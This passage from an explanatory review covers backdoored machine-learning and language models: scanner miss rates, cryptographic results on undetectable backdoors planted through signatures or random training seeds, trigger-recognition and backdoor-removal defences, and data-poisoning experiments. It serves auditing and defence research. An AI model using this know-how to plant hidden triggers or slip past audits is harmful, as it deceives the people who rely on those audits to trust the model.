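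None of the searches for a trigger would detect poisoned data that changes a model's answers for everyone, for example by teaching it that California is larger than Texas. An auditor could discover this only by asking about the two states, or about enough other facts to notice that something was wrong.

### What a clean scan justifies

How much reassurance a clean result gives depends on how often the scanner misses a backdoor. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a backdoor before the scan and $m$ the probability that the scanner would miss it. If the scanner never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean scan is

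$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors, so the miss rate $m$ is about 0.12, and a clean scan lowers the probability to about 0.12%. This is a worthwhile improvement for a test that needs no training data and no second model.

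But the calculation assumes that any backdoor would resemble those in the tests. If the company thinks a backdoor has a 50% chance of being a kind the scanner can't detect, $m$ rises to 0.56, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is about 0.56%. If the company is worried only about poisoned web pages, these studies can't give a reliable estimate of $m$.

A clean scan is therefore most useful when a company downloads a fine-tuned model from an uploader it doesn't know and fears that someone has added a trigger with a fixed response. The auditor should record the file's hash, the scanner and its settings, and the behaviours it tested for, so that others can tell which backdoors the scan might have found. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result from their method doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour, and recommend using the method alongside other audits.

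## Mathematical limits on finding backdoors

Scanners will probably improve, but cryptographers have proved that, in certain settings, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In other settings, theorists have proved that a defender can recognise a trigger when someone uses it, or make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Almost all of these results concern an attacker who builds the model, not one who can only plant web pages for it to train on.

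### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

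To define undetectability, they compare the dishonest company's models with those of an honest one. Suppose an auditor has a test $A$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a practical amount of time satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(M_{\text{backdoored}})=1]-\Pr[A(M_{\text{clean}})=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ is roughly the length of the secret key, and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$. "Practical" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A test that flagged 30% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones would violate the definition, while one that flagged 30% of both would be useless for telling them apart.

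### An auditor who can only query the model

The first result works like the digital signatures on model files. The trigger corresponds to a valid signature, which the model can check but only the holder of the secret key can produce.

This result covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, an auditor can query the original and backdoored models as often as she likes without finding an input on which they differ, because finding one would require forging a signature. Even seeing working triggers wouldn't help her make a new one.

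An auditor who can read the weights might notice the checking mechanism, since the proof doesn't rule this out. But she couldn't find an input that activates it. Scanners that confirm a suspected backdoor by trying candidate triggers on the model would therefore fail.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it behaves identically but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. However, a user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

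A hash check would still expose an altered copy, so the result is most worrying when the developer is the attacker and no clean original exists.

### An auditor who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove for only two simple kinds of model that a backdoor can be undetectable to an auditor who has the weights. One uses random Fourier features, an older method in which the first layer's weights stay random and training changes only the last layer. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random weights and the common ReLU activation function.

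In both cases, the attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on this assumption. The second proof assumes that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find. These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature kind, because anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out the key.

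This result does not cover language models, because their developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive that training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a large class of deep feedforward networks. The weights of the backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution as those of models trained without a backdoor, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor's secret key lets its holder find very different inputs to which the model gives unusually similar outputs. This is a real weakness, but it is different from making a programming model insert a security hole on command.

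These results also show that, under some proofs of training, a developer could plant a backdoor through the random numbers and still prove that it ran the right program on the declared data. To prevent this, the auditor could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. The dataset-derived seed of Choi and colleagues should also work, but Training Witnesses would need an additional check on the starting weights.

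### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question. The defender receives a model together with one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ with yes-or-no answers, and a probability distribution over inputs.
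2. The trigger $x^*$ is a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal probability, and must say which.

Both functions have to come from the same class $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees of a certain size. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed probability of winning is

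$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor", so the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

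The defender can win by learning a new copy of the function from the suspect model's own answers. Suppose the attacker changed one answer in 100,000 and the defender collects answers to 20,000 random inputs. The chance that any of them was changed is about 18%. If none was changed and the VC dimension is 20, the copy will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time, so it will usually match the clean function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the copies and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model's answer.

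The numbers are much less favourable for language models. A neural network's VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as its number of weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, the guarantee would therefore apply only to changes affecting far fewer than one input in 32 billion, and each vote would need far more than 32 billion answers. A random phrase can easily be that rare, but the defence would require too much computation to be practical. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

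With realistic limits on computing time, the defender can still win if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn any function in it from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can do barely better than guessing if the class contains every circuit of reasonable size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

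Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the result. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a uniformly random input needs 30 or more questions is at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs many questions to single them out, so the defender can count the questions, which is faster than learning a copy of the tree. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, based on how a model reaches an answer, but they have few examples so far.

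These guarantees require the trigger to be chosen at random. They hold on average over triggers, so they do not cover an attacker who can pick an input on which the defence fails.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that no test can detect, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. The defender never relies on the suspect model's answer to the input in question, and instead works out an answer from other inputs.

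Suppose the correct answers follow the line $y=3x+2$, but an attacker has made the model answer 0 at $x=10$. The defender asks about $x=2$ and $x=5$ and gets 8 and 17. The line through these two points gives the correct answer of 32 at $x=10$. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so an occasional false answer does not change the result.

The full method does the same in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial and the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. For a linear function, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least about $n$ examples.

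The drawback is that small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the basic version for linear functions of $n$ variables, the suspect model's error on most inputs must be about $20n$ times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. With 1,000 variables, guaranteeing an answer to within 1 would require a model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs.

They also have a method that produces a complete clean model. It applies to yes-or-no inputs where a limited number of strong patterns determine the correct answer, as in shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trustworthy data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

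Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they let the attacker choose the input, but they assume that the attacker doesn't control the correct answers or the distribution of inputs. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a small sample, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure.

That assumption is the main obstacle to using the method on language models, since nobody has shown that good answers to ordinary prompts follow such a simple formula. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method that only queries the model can beat learning from scratch for every kind of data. They call their results preliminary and ask whether broader families of real data have a suitable structure.

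An earlier defence, proposed by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, needs less structure. The defender adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger change.

### What a data contributor could hide

Someone who plants web pages can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Their backdoor has to be one that ordinary training can learn from documents, so the proofs of undetectability don't apply.

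In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably fail their test of undetectability, because poisoned examples can leave statistical traces inside a model. They based this on existing detection methods and did not prove it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which studies an attacker who changes the weights, finds no earlier poisoning attack with a formal guarantee that no efficient test can detect it.

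Other theorems show that poisoning can work, but not whether anyone could detect it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor those models if the attacker knows some general properties of the data. It leaves provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves a more general result for training that minimises errors on the combined clean and poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the VC dimension and the desired reliability, but not on the amount of clean data. This fits the experiments of Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents needed was roughly constant. It doesn't explain why 250 were enough, because a language model's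 VC dimension would make the number given by the theorem enormous.

The closest result to a theorem about detecting a data contributor's backdoor is in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026). Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence training only through labelled examples, some of which pair triggers with a bad response, and asks whether a defender can work out the rule that makes an input a trigger.

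If training teaches the model this rule, the training procedure is a way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, as a secret signature check would be, poisoning can't teach it to the model either. Known cryptographic backdoors are inserted by other means. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues wrote theirs directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

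Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the models and the reconstructions scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

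But the models classified 82% to 87% of their training sequences correctly under the harder rule. They had memorised many individual triggers without learning what the triggers had in common. An attacker who reuses a trigger from the poisoned documents doesn't need the model to have learned a general rule, and the theorem doesn't help a defender find that trigger.

The theorem also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. It doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. It also excludes poisoned texts that the attacker has optimised against a secret, such as the marker texts of Bouaziz and colleagues.

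Kaneko also tried to get the examples from the model itself, using an existing search tool. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten usually failed. The search also relied on knowing the backdoor's reply.

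For a fixed phrase like the one Souly and colleagues used, the rule is trivial to work out from a few examples. The defender still has to find those examples in the training data, and none of these theorems establishes how hard that has to be.
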